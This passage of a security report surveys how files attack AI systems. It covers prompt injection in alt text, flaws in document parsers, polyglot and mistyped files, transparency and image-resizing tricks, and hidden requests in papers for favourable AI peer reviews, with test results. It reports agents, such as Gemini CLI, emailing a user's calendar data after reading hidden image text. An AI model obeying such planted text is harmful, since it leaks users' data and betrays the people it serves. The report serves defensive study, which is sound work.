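A developer could prevent attacks through alt text by deleting it, but blind visitors rely on it to know what an image shows. Even changing it for the benefit of agents can harm these visitors. Roselli (2025), an accessibility specialist, argues in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* that OpenAI's advice about ARIA labels makes the web worse. A label written to attract or steer an agent may be long, repetitive or misleading when a screen reader reads it aloud.

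Deleting alt text only from the agent's copy of the page would leave it available to blind visitors, but the agent would lose the information it contains. Many buttons show an icon and no words, and their only name is in the alt text or an ARIA label. The sample tree in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* contains an image with no name, so a model that receives only the tree can detect the image but not what it shows. Many sites already leave such gaps, as *Building Browser Agents* points out, and deletion would add more.

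Deletion would also leave attackers other places to put instructions. In Guo and Wei's benchmark, commands in the visible body text accounted for 49% of the attacks that still succeeded after the defences. In the Android tests, an instruction written openly in a shopping list succeeded in 18 of 20 MobileRun trials with each model. That was about as often as the hidden instruction with Gemma, and more often with Qwen.

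Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend recording where each piece of text came from and whether the user could see it. They also suggest comparing the tree with a screenshot to flag text missing from the screen. On web pages, that comparison would also flag every legitimate image description, since alt text isn't meant to be visible. Finally, they propose checking actions against the user's request, so that an agent summarising a note would need permission to open the phone's settings. They didn't test these defences.

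Saxton's system has a stricter rule of this kind. After a part of the system reads a web page, a separate program stops that part from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of the run. Saxton's extractor drops alt text, but a developer could apply the same rule to an agent that reads image descriptions, because the rule applies wherever in the page an instruction is hidden.

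## Embedded scripts and flaws in file-reading software

Ordinary programs run active content, such as scripts embedded in a file, so it can take effect without a model reading and following it, unlike an instruction hidden in a web page. Some malicious files don't need a script because they trigger a bug in the software that opens them.

### What can happen to a script

A supplier might send an invoice as an HTML file that contains a few lines of JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. If the recipient's software passes the file's source code to a language model, the script does not run, because the model receives it as text and can only predict tokens. The model may still treat a comment in the code as an instruction, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection.

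If an employee opens the invoice in a browser, the browser runs the script. The same can happen in an AI product if the chat interface puts code from a file or an answer into its web page without first making it harmless. The browser then treats the script as part of the chat, even if the model summarised the invoice correctly.

An agent can also start the script with its own tools. It might load the invoice in a browser to take a screenshot, or copy the code into a shell. The browser or shell then executes the script, which may gain access to whatever that tool can reach.

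### Which programs run scripts

The format determines whether a file can hold a script, and the program that opens the file determines whether the script runs.

| Format | Programs that may run its scripts | Programs that normally don't |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | Adobe Acrobat and, with tighter limits, the viewers in browsers | Text extractors |
| SVG | A browser that opens the drawing directly or finds its code in a page | A browser that loads the drawing as an ordinary image |
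| HTML | Browsers, including those that agents and converters control | Extractors that only read the text between tags |
| Office | Word, Excel and PowerPoint, if their settings allow macros | Text extractors such as python-docx |

Macros are small programs that automate work in Office. Microsoft gives documents with macros their own file types, and since 2022 Office has blocked macros in files from the internet by default. An agent that only extracts a workbook's text doesn't run the macros in it, but an agent that operates Excel on an employee's computer relies on the same block that protects the employee.

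A new feature can make a previously harmless file type dangerous. Windows Notepad treated Markdown files as plain text until Microsoft added formatting in 2025, as Help Net Security's *Windows Notepad Markdown feature opens door to RCE (CVE-2026-20841)* explains. After that, clicking a malicious link in a Markdown file could run another file without a warning, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Windows 11 Notepad update addresses Markdown link issue*. Microsoft fixed the flaw, publicly recorded as CVE-2026-20841, in February 2026 and knew of no attacks at the time.

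### Scripts in a chat window and a converter

ChatGPT once rendered SVG images directly in the chat page instead of showing their code as text. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), states that this affected the service up to 30 March 2025 and let an attacker insert HTML into the page. Cyber Security News reports that the content took effect when somebody reopened the chat or followed a public link to it, so a shared chat could affect people who had never seen the original file.

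The two accounts differ on how serious the flaw was. Inserted HTML may only display a false message or link, which can still help a fraudster. Cyber Security News, however, describes the flaw as stored cross-site scripting, in which a script saved on a website runs in later visitors' browsers. The official record doesn't describe it that way, and it lists no fix. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that found no exploitation as of May 2025.

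Docling, one of the extractors in Li's Office tests, had a similar problem in a feature that opens HTML files in a browser to make page images. The browser could run scripts from an untrusted file and contact a company's internal services, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-44016 Detail* (2026). The feature was off by default. Developers may make page images as a defence against hidden text, but if they use a browser to do it, the browser will run scripts unless they prevent it.

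### Files that exploit a bug

A parser must safely handle any bytes a file contains, including combinations that no legitimate program would write. If its programmers failed to handle one of these combinations, a malicious file may make the parser reveal data, overwrite other files or run the attacker's code, all before the model receives anything.

#### ExifTool

NVD's *CVE-2021-22204 Detail* describes a flaw in how the metadata reader ExifTool handled DjVu, a format for scanned documents. A malicious image could run code when ExifTool parsed it. The entry links to published exploits against GitLab, a platform for storing code. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021.

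Kaspersky's researchers later found another flaw, which affects ExifTool only on Macs. Kaspersky's *The ExifTool vulnerability* explains that a vulnerable version could execute commands stored in an image's metadata. The command runs even if no model reads the field. *CVE-2026-3102* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, places the bug in a function that sets tags, so an agent that only prints a photograph's date may not trigger it.

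Kaspersky calls the flaw critical, while INCIBE rates it low, medium or high depending on the version of the scoring system. MarkItDown does not run ExifTool versions with a known flaw, but a minimum version chosen to exclude the 2021 flaw would still allow versions with the 2026 flaw.

#### Apache Tika

Apache Tika, another extractor from Li's tests, had a flaw in how it read XFA forms, which are XML forms inside PDFs. XML documents can refer to content stored elsewhere, and Tika could follow such references in a malicious form. ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025) reports that this could expose internal data, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, and notes that many search indexing systems use Tika.

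The Apache project had to announce the flaw twice. Its first notice, CVE-2025-54988, named the PDF module, through which the malicious form enters. But the faulty code was in Tika's core, so a company that had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable (NVD, *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*). Allison (2025) published the wider list of affected parts on 4 December in *CVE-2025-66516*. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *Apache Tika core, Apache Tika parsers, Apache Tika PDF parser module* records a proof of concept but no attacks.

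#### PDF viewers

PDF.js is the PDF viewer in Firefox, and developers also build it into their own web applications, for example to preview uploaded files. A missing check in its font handling let a PDF run JavaScript inside the viewer (GCVE, 2024). Turning off scripts in PDFs would not have removed the bug, because it was in the font handling. CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Mozilla PDF.js* warned that applications using the viewer were vulnerable too, so updating Firefox would not protect a company whose own software contained an old copy. WA SOC's *PDF.js Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024) reported no evidence of attacks on the Western Australian government's networks at the time.

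Attackers exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat and Reader before Adobe (2026) released a fix on 11 April. Adobe also confirmed the attacks. The Hacker News' *Acrobat Reader Flaw CVE-2026-34621* (2026) reports that security researcher Haifei Li found PDFs that ran malicious JavaScript when opened, possibly since December 2025. An AI system that reads PDFs with other software would not have this flaw, but an employee who opened the original in Acrobat to check the system's summary could have triggered it.

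### Converters built for AI systems

Programs built specifically to prepare documents for models also have flaws. The *Docling* page on the aggregator cve.yack.one lists 18 for Docling and its core library in 2026, ten of them published on 5 October. A long list can partly reflect close scrutiny, and another aggregator's page, *docling*, rates only five of the main program's 16 flaws as high severity.

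Several flaws let a document pull in files from the computer that was converting it. Before version 2.91.0, Docling's reader for LaTeX, a typesetting format common in science, could include configuration files or passwords in its output. Its OpenDocument reader could include local image files until version 2.120.3. This material would appear in the output as part of the document, so a model could easily include it in a summary.

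A small file could also exhaust the computer's memory. One such flaw, involving tables, affected every version of Docling from 2.0.0 until 2.131.0, and Docling's time limit did not stop the conversion.

Other October entries concern settings that did not reliably block what they were meant to block. Docling could send page images to a remote text-recognition service even when the operator had turned remote services off, though only to an address the operator had configured. It also loaded external plug-ins before checking whether the operator allowed them.

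Docling 2.91.0 fixed the script problem in the browser feature but introduced a faulty check on web addresses. If the operator had enabled remote fetching, a malicious document could get past the check and reach internal services. Operators needed version 2.132.0 to get all the October fixes.

Unstructured, another open-source library for preparing documents, had a flaw in how it handled Outlook messages. An attacker could use a malicious message with an attachment to write or overwrite files anywhere on the system (GCVE, 2026).

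### Images and sound

The decoder that prepares a photograph for a vision model can have flaws too. According to NVD, vLLM, which companies use to run models on their own servers, responded to an invalid image with an error message that revealed a memory address. The leak reduced the guesses needed to defeat a standard protection from about four billion to about eight. An attacker who combined the leak with a separate flaw in an image decoder might be able to run code on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the problem critical because the attacker doesn't need to log in or get a user to do anything.

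AI features can also expose decoders that strangers previously had no easy way to reach. Project Zero (2026), Google's vulnerability research team, gives the example of Google Messages, which transcribes incoming audio before the recipient interacts with the message. For transcription, Android phones make every decoder accessible, including a Dolby decoder for formats used mostly in films and television. After about three weeks of preparation, a researcher found an exploitable flaw in the Dolby decoder in less than two days.

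Project Zero told Dolby about the flaw in June 2025, and 139 days passed before any Android phone received a fix. Google's Pixel phones received theirs in January 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public. The team could not exploit the same decoder on Macs or iPhones because a compiler setting had added a memory check. Project Zero recommends keeping rarely used decoders away from files that a phone processes automatically.

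### What a model's training can prevent

The table compares the flaws discussed above and one in Excel discussed below. The last column gives information about attacks from official records and software makers' notices.

| Software and CVE number | Affected part | Possible consequence | Fixed in | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExifTool, 2021-22204 | DjVu files | Runs the attacker's code | 12.24 | Yes |
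| ExifTool on Macs, 2026-3102 | PNG metadata | Runs commands | 13.50 | No, but exploit public |
| Apache Tika, 2025-54988 and 2025-66516 | PDF forms | Exposes internal data | tika-core 3.2.2 | No, but proof of concept exists |
| PDF.js, 2024-4367 | Fonts | Runs JavaScript in the viewer | 4.2.67 | No, but proof of concept exists |
| Acrobat and Reader, 2026-34621 | JavaScript objects | Runs the attacker's code | 26.001.21411 (other numbers for Acrobat 2024) | Yes |
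| ChatGPT, 2025-43714 | SVG display | Inserts HTML into a chat | None named | No |
| Docling, 2026-44016 | Optional HTML rendering | Runs scripts, contacts internal services | 2.91.0 | No |
| Unstructured, 2025-64712 | Outlook messages | Overwrites files | 0.18.18 | No |
| vLLM, 2026-22778 | Image and video input | Runs the attacker's code | 0.14.1 | None mentioned |
| Excel, 2026-26144 | Web content | Makes Copilot send data out | March 2026 update | No |

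Attacks are confirmed only for the 2021 ExifTool flaw and the Acrobat flaw, and neither record mentions an AI system as a target. But the absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. CISA assessed the Unstructured flaw less than two hours after its publication, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-44016* shows that CISA assessed the Docling flaw on the day of publication, so neither assessment could cover later attacks.

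Unlike prompt injection, exploiting a parser flaw doesn't depend on the model following the attacker's instructions. An attacker needs only a vulnerable program and a file that reaches it. A bug in ExifTool, for example, can let a malicious file run code before the model sees ExifTool's output, so the model's resistance to injected instructions can't prevent it. A cautious model might decline to open a suspicious file, but it often has to run a parser to learn what the file contains.

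Once someone finds a parser bug, an update can remove it, whereas David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. But the operator has to know which parsers are in use, which is harder when an agent picks its own tools. Isolating the parsers, discussed in the section on cleaning files, can limit the harm from undiscovered bugs.

The Excel flaw involved both the file-reading software and the agent. Zero Day Initiative's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) describes a simple cross-site scripting bug that an attacker could use to make Microsoft's Copilot Agent send data out. Microsoft called this a "zero-click" attack, according to Sophos' *March Patch Tuesday visits 15 product families*. Yet the Microsoft data in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) lists user interaction as required. Both descriptions could be true if someone had to open the workbook but didn't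 have to click anything afterwards.

If the script worked by giving Copilot instructions, a more resistant model might have refused them. If it used Copilot's network access directly, training the model to resist such instructions would have made no difference. In either case, blocking Copilot's connections to unapproved addresses could have stopped the data from leaving.

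## Polyglot files and mistaken file types

A flaw in a parser can do harm only if a file reaches that parser. Most systems choose a parser by identifying the file's type, but different methods of identification can produce different results. An attacker can exploit these differences by mislabeling a file, changing it slightly, or using a polyglot file, which is valid in two or more formats.

### How software identifies a file

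Suppose a supplier emails a PDF invoice to a company whose AI agent prepares payments. The simplest clue to the file's type is its extension, ".pdf", which the sender can change without altering the contents.

Browsers and email programs also send a declared type, or MIME type, a short label such as "application/pdf". The receiving software can use this label without opening the file, but the label comes from the sender too. According to Vaadin's *File Attachments*, part of the documentation for a web application framework, the framework's built-in AI connections send images, text, PDFs, audio and video to the model. An attachment with any other declared type still appears in the conversation, but the model doesn't receive its contents. If the invoice arrived with an unsupported label, an employee could see it in the chat and assume the model had read it.

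Software can also identify a file's type from its contents. Files in many formats begin with a fixed signature, and the Unix utility "file" identifies most files by comparing their opening bytes with known signatures. Renaming a file doesn't affect this method, but scripts and other text files often have no signature. According to *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026), signature-based tools perform relatively poorly on text files.

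Google's open-source tool Magika uses a small neural network instead. *Magika* (2025) reports an average F1 (the measure used in the tests on policy documents) of 99% on a test set of over a million files covering more than a hundred file types.

The most thorough method is to parse the whole file. This takes longer, and it exposes the parser to a malicious file before the system has identified it. The file's type may still be unclear after parsing, because many programs accept files that break their format's rules. Slides from the security conference hack.lu (2025) describe a real malicious PDF that the file utility classed as unknown data and Magika as a certificate. A few stray bytes came before the start of the PDF. The specification doesn't provide for this, but almost all PDF viewers accept it.

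### A misrouted PDF in Gmail

Gmail uses Magika, along with other checks, to send attachments to specialised malware scanners, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could get a file sent to the wrong scanner. Most of them worked at Google, and one was a co-creator of Magika.

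The researchers searched for byte changes that made Magika misidentify a file without affecting how the file worked. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases across seven common formats. Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of a file, regardless of the file's size, so a small change can have a large effect. The team then sent a modified malicious PDF through Gmail to its own account, and Gmail delivered it.

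The demonstration worked only because the researchers had removed the file's extension. Gmail immediately blocked programs with the extension ".exe", and it appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner without using Magika. The recipient could still open the file without an extension on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, which identified it by another method and opened it in a PDF viewer. Google has since deployed a stronger version of Magika. In tests of that version, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

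An AI agent that opens attachments with its own tools faces much the same problem as the Ubuntu user. The scanner that approved the file and the program that opens it may have identified it as different file types.

### Why one file can be valid in two formats

Changing a few bytes makes a tool misidentify a file's type. A polyglot is valid as more than one type, so a tool can correctly identify one and miss the others.

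Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka*, an overview published in August 2026, explains why polyglots are possible. Most programs read a file from its first byte, but a program that opens ZIP archives finds the contents through information stored at the end, so it can still open an archive with unrelated data at the start. Other programs skip unfamiliar data until they reach a marker they recognise. Many formats also allow comments or extra data that programs ignore. If each format tolerates extra data where the other keeps its content, a single file can be valid in both. Java packages, Android apps and Office files are all ZIP archives inside, so they have the same tolerance.

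Format designers often allowed this flexibility for good reasons. In *Where the Polyglots Are* (2024), Koch, Dixon and colleagues give the example of DICOM, a medical format designed to let hospital staff combine several kinds of image in one patient's file. Polyglots would be much harder to make if every format required its own signature in the same fixed position, since two signatures can't occupy the same place. But the researchers reject this as impractical because it would invalidate an enormous number of existing files.

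In 2012, Popescu described an attack in which a customer opens a PDF that authorises a bank transfer and signs it digitally. The file is also a valid TIFF image, which shows the same form with a much larger amount. The attacker changes only the file's extension before forwarding it to the bank, where the computer opens it as an image. The signature is still valid because the file's contents haven't changed. The PDF Association suggests checking digital signatures to protect against altered documents, but here the check would succeed and the bank would still see the wrong amount.

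### Polyglots in real attacks

Koch and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first survey of polyglots in real attacks. Between November 2022 and January 2023, they searched public security reports and found 15 attack chains (sequences of steps leading to an infection) that used polyglots. They also obtained 30 different samples. They left out files that only hid encrypted instructions for another piece of malware, because no standard program could read those instructions as a second format.

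The researchers call the format a file appears to have its overt format and the other its covert format. The table groups the 30 samples they list.

| Overt format | Covert format | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Windows program or library | HTA, a Windows application written in web languages | 10 |
| JPEG, GIF or PNG image | PHP, a language for web servers | 10 |
| BMP image | HTA | 4 |
| Windows installer | Java package | 3 |
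| JPEG or PNG image | ZIP or RAR archive | 2 |
| Windows help file | HTA | 1 |

Images were the overt format in 16 of the 30 samples. HTA was the covert format in half of them, probably because the Windows component that runs HTA files is unusually tolerant and skips anything it can't interpret until it finds a script.

A polyglot normally has to be opened in its covert format by another program or script. In attacks that spread the banking malware IcedID, the victim opened a help file and saw a harmless window, while a script in the help file started the HTA application hidden in the same file. The North Korean group Lazarus used a macro in a Word document to prepare and run its polyglots. PHP code inside an image can run on a web server that treats the file as a program, while the server's log may show only that someone viewed an image.

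Kaspersky says attackers have increasingly used polyglots in recent years, but it gives no counts. Its examples include an attachment from the group Head Mare that was both a ZIP archive and a Windows program. The archive contained a shortcut that looked like a PDF, and clicking it ran the attachment as a program. The Japanese security organisation JPCERT documented a file that most scanners identified as a harmless PDF. Its extension made Office open it as a Word document, which contained malicious macros.

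Researchers also joined two ZIP archives into one file and found that some popular archive tools displayed only the first archive's contents, some only the second's, and some both. An agent that can choose between several unpacking programs, as in Anthropic's sandbox, might therefore find different contents depending on which program it uses.

### Why detection tools miss polyglots

Malware scanners commonly identify a file's type and then search only for threats that affect that type. If a scanner stops at the first format it recognises in a polyglot file, it may never examine the second. Koch and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Jana and Shmatikov in which files that fitted several formats evaded 20 of 36 malware detectors. In a 2020 test by Bridges and colleagues, four leading commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java packages. Koch and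 colleagues suspect that the products treated all the files as images, but they can't prove it.

The Oak Ridge team tested five tools for identifying file types or finding embedded files, including polyfile and polydet, which were chosen because they could recognise polyglots. The best F1 was 93.32% for deciding whether a file was a polyglot and 83.74% for naming every format in it. The tools' main weakness in detecting polyglots was missing them rather than raising false alarms. The `file` utility was very accurate at naming the first format but poor at finding a second. It also gave JavaScript and PowerShell scripts the same label as ordinary text, so an analyst couldn't tell a script from a harmless log. Polyfile and polydet had the same problem because they used the same library.

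The team then trained its own detector, PolyConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. It achieved an F1 score of 99.20% for detecting polyglots and 99.47% for identifying their formats. The training set contained more than 1.1 million artificial polyglots in 32 combinations of formats. All of these polyglots were harmless, so the network had to learn to recognise a second format rather than malicious code.

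PolyConv's F1 of 99.20% is less impressive than it looks, because the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. If F1 is calculated in the usual way, a program that called every file a polyglot would score about 97.7% on this test set, higher than any existing tool scored. PolyConv did better, but F1 on a test set made up mostly of polyglots is a poor measure of how often a detector raises false alarms. A company would need to know that rate, because almost every file in its inbox is ordinary.

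PolyConv's network design also seems to have mattered less than its training data. An existing malware-detection network, retrained on the same files, scored 0.99989 out of a maximum of 1, compared with PolyConv's 0.99998. Neither result shows how well the networks would recognise unfamiliar combinations. The researchers point out that they didn't cover Office formats thoroughly, and that a large enough file could exceed what PolyConv can read. They also built a tool that cleans images, described in the section on cleaning files.

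### Polyglots and AI agents

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2025), by Koch, Oesch and colleagues, warns at the start of its published abstract that polyglots are a problem for "generative AI web interfaces" that identify a file's format to decide how to handle it safely. The preprint's abstract mentioned malware detectors and tools for uploading and cleaning files, but not AI. Both abstracts give the same 30 samples, 15 attack chains and headline detection results. The survey ended in January 2023, before people could upload files to ChatGPT, so its samples are not evidence of attacks on AI products.

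No polyglot attack on a deployed multimodal agent appears to be publicly documented. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes an attack that used resized images against several AI products. It lists polyglots only as a subject for future work. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, partly because reports about polyglots don't always use the word, as the Oak Ridge researchers found.

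Writers sometimes apply the term "polyglot" too broadly, to any SVG drawing that contains text or a script. The SVG format allows both, so their presence doesn't make the file valid in a second format. The drawing may still carry a prompt injection or run a script, but a check for a second file format would not detect either.

Many of the surveyed polyglots would also do nothing in an agent's sandbox. HTA files need a Windows component, and PHP code needs software that runs PHP. A vision model given an image polyglot directly receives only the picture's pixels. The risk is greater for an agent that works on an employee's Windows computer or tries one program after another when a file won't open.

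### Type confusion in n8n

A mistaken type, with no polyglot involved, caused a serious flaw in n8n, a platform for AI agents. Companies use n8n to connect language models with email, databases and other services. *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) describes the flaw, which is in the web forms that people use to send files to these systems, such as a form for uploading CVs to a job application.

When somebody submits a form, their browser declares how it has encoded the data, and n8n used this declaration to choose a parser. The upload parser saved each file in a temporary location that the sender couldn't control, but the code behind the form didn't check that this parser had run. A sender could therefore declare a different encoding to bypass the parser, then give the location of a file on n8n's own server, which n8n would fetch and treat as the upload.

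In Attias's demonstration, the form supplied documents to a company's retrieval store. An internal file from the server entered the store, and Attias then asked the company's chat assistant for the file's contents. Resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the leak, because the assistant was answering a question about a stored document, as intended. The files Attias obtained this way contained enough information to log in as the administrator and run commands on the server.

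Attias gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and estimates that it affected 100,000 servers. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026), more cautiously describes a flaw that let an attacker read files through certain workflows that use forms, with further harm depending on how the company had set up n8n. The flaw affected versions from 1.65.0 until 1.121.0, which n8n released in November 2025, nine days after Attias reported the problem. An assessment in the record lists no exploitation as of 8 January 2026, but Attias had published the details only the day before.

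n8n has had other flaws of this kind. GitLab's advisory database describes an earlier one in which a logged-in user could upload a web page containing a script and control the type n8n declared when it sent the file to a browser. Another user's browser could then run the script, which might let the attacker take over that user's account. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-2x35-3fw4-9jr4* (2026) reported a flaw in the step that sends email. The mail library could mistake a value supplied by an attacker for the location of a file and reveal that file's contents. This confusion was about a value inside the program, not a file's format, and it required a configuration that n8n doesn't use by default.

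### Images that people and models see differently

Even when software identifies an image's format correctly, a person and a model can see different pictures, because the program that displays the image and the one that prepares it for the model may treat rotation, animation, transparency or size differently. Software that discards a photograph's orientation field can give the model a sideways picture (see the section on image metadata). If software keeps only one frame of an animated image, the model receives a still while a person sees the animation.

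#### Transparency

Some image formats store a transparency value, called the alpha channel, with each pixel's colours. An image viewer uses this value to blend the pixel with the background. If the software that prepares images for a model discards the alpha channel, the model receives the unblended colours, which can form a different picture.

*Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) demonstrated this with a stock chart. A person saw prices rising, while the February 2024 version of GPT-4 Vision described them as falling. The same researchers had earlier found the effect in 16 vision systems. Among other limits, the method required the two pictures to have roughly similar light and dark tones.

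A better-known attack is AlphaDog, which Guenevere Chen and Qi Xia developed at the University of Texas at San Antonio. It changes an image's transparency so that people and machines see different things (UTSA, 2024). *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025), a study of transparency in video, reports that AlphaDog had a 100% success rate and didn't need access to the target model. A perfect score is plausible if the software always discards the alpha channel, since the model then can't recover the picture a person sees.

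These results describe systems from 2024 or earlier, and current services may process transparency differently. A developer can check by sending a product a partly transparent test image. To remove the mismatch, the developer could blend the image with the background that users see, then send the result to the model.

#### Resizing

Many AI systems shrink large images before sending them to a model. The resizing program calculates each new pixel from a few of the old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows how the program does this can prepare an image that looks harmless at full size but shows readable text when shrunk.

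In August 2025, Trail of Bits reported successful attacks of this kind on six routes to AI products:

- Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The researchers first had to work out how each system resized images, because software libraries do this differently. The user had little chance of noticing the hidden text, because Gemini CLI showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image instead of the smaller one the model received.

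In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI an apparently harmless image, and the agent emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. It didn't ask for confirmation because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, an automation service, with a setting that approved every action.

Google replied that the attack needed non-default settings such as automatic approval, according to the podcast Daily Security Review, but Trail of Bits describes automatic approval as part of Zapier's default configuration. They could both be right if Gemini CLI asks for approval by default and Zapier's setup turns this off. Google's reply concerns what the agent did after reading the text, and doesn't dispute that the model received text the user couldn't see. The Trail of Bits article doesn't mention a fix for any of the products.

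Later studies have found very different rates at which resizing reveals text. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports an 84.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for images prepared without feedback from the model. The system repeatedly adjusted each image in response to the model's answers, so the higher figure applies to an attacker who can make many attempts.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, finalized their 300 images before testing them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack succeeded if the model didn't report the hidden text at the original 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. The table gives the average for the four models.

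| Size after shrinking | Share of the original pixels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.6% | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 6.3% | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 19.1% | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 43.1% | 5.60% |

With this method, the text became readable mainly when the image lost nearly all its pixels. The researchers describe the smallest size as a stress test and don't assume that deployed products shrink images that much. Trail of Bits designed its images for the resizing software in each product, so the low rates at larger sizes don't show that those products were safe.

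Zhao and colleagues placed their images on web pages and gave the pages to two agents, which noticed the hidden instructions much more often than they acted on them. The agent using Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. Over 300 cases each, the Gemini agent took 12 harmful actions and the GPT-4o agent took 11, compared with seven and five in the baseline tests.

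The researchers also tested defences on a separate set of images. Blurring, compressing or partly masking the image barely changed the success rate, which stayed between 67% and 69%. A detector called ScaleGuard worked better. It compares the original with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text consistently appears only in the smaller ones. ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15% when the researchers adapted their attack to the detector. It didn't reject any of the 110 clean images in the two tests, but it has to read every image ten times, and the researchers didn't measure the delay.

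Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product must resize an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive. The company puts more weight on requiring the user's explicit approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar data from being emailed.

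## Incidents and demonstrations against deployed products

People have hidden text for AI systems in academic papers, CVs, court filings, emails and websites. Public reports usually show that someone tried this, but seldom show whether it changed a decision. In tests, security researchers have made commercial products run code or reveal private data.

### Academic papers

#### Hidden requests for good reviews

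Some peer reviewers pass manuscripts to a chatbot even where the rules forbid it. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints on arXiv contained hidden text asking AI tools for favourable reviews, in white letters or extremely small type. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers. The hidden text in at least ten demanded a positive review, and in three it asked the model to recommend acceptance.

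The authors disagreed about whether this was cheating. A co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it would write guidelines on AI use. A co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. But a request for praise doesn't expose a lazy reviewer, and it benefits the author if the reviewer doesn't notice it.

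ICML made much the same distinction. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), it called hidden text meant to win a favourable review misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models. It compared this to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. It accepted hidden text meant only to detect AI use. ICML's current *Peer-review Ethics* rules forbid authors from attempting any prompt injection. ICML can reject every paper an offending author has submitted, whether or not all the co-authors knew.

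#### Did the requests work?

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested how hidden text in papers affects AI-written reviews. They first asked four researchers what they would type to get a chatbot to review a paper. They then took 26 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected and added white text in a tiny font. The hidden text had one of three aims: to raise the paper's score, to plant a telltale sign of AI use in the review, or to distract the model so that it wrote no review. They wrote two versions of the text for each of the first two aims and one for the third.

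They submitted every combination of paper, hidden text and reviewer's request to GPT-4o ten times (26 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 5,200 attempts), plus 1,040 attempts with unaltered papers, all by hand in the chat window, as a reviewer would. They tested the other models on only two papers because of cost and usage limits. Scores in the table are out of ten, and a slash separates the two versions.

| Model | Papers | Average score, unaltered | Average score, hidden request for a high score | Reviews with the planted sign | Attempts that produced no review |
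|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.9 | 9.8 / 9.0 | 78% / 35% | 100% |
| o3 | 2 | 6.4 | 9.4 / 8.2 | 100% / 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2 | 7.8 / 8.2 | 63% / 49% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

These results are for models from 2025, and the researchers adapted the hidden text to each company's models. The Claude figure comes from 40 attempts with text written for Claude, after the versions for other models had failed.

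GPT-4o gave rejected papers nearly eight out of ten even without hidden text, so a dishonest author whose reviewer used it would already have received a favourable review. Adding hidden text made the review more favourable still. o3 was more critical, which left more room for its scores to rise, and hidden text raised its average score by three points.

The planted signs worked best when they suited the paper. GPT-4o mentioned one sign, the name of an irrelevant mathematical theorem, in 80% of its reviews of a paper with a lot of theory but in only 3% of its reviews of a paper with no theory.

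Collu and colleagues also tested five of the hidden texts that Lin had found in real preprints. Adding them to two papers did not measurably change the scores GPT-4o gave. The model had confirmed, when asked in an earlier trial with one of these texts, that it could see a hidden instruction, so the text had reached it. The researchers suggest that the blunt demands in the preprints conflicted with the reviewer's request for a balanced assessment, whereas the researchers' own versions read like another of the reviewer's preferences.

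They conclude that the texts in real preprints did not meaningfully affect peer review. Their evidence, from one model and two papers, doesn't fully support this. GPT-4o's generous scores would also have made a small improvement hard to detect. Nobody knows which chatbots the real reviewers used.

Changing the software that read the PDF did not help in these tests. ChatPDF, a separate service that does its own text extraction and passes the result to OpenAI's models, mentioned the irrelevant theorem in five of six summaries.

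#### Hidden text added by the organisers

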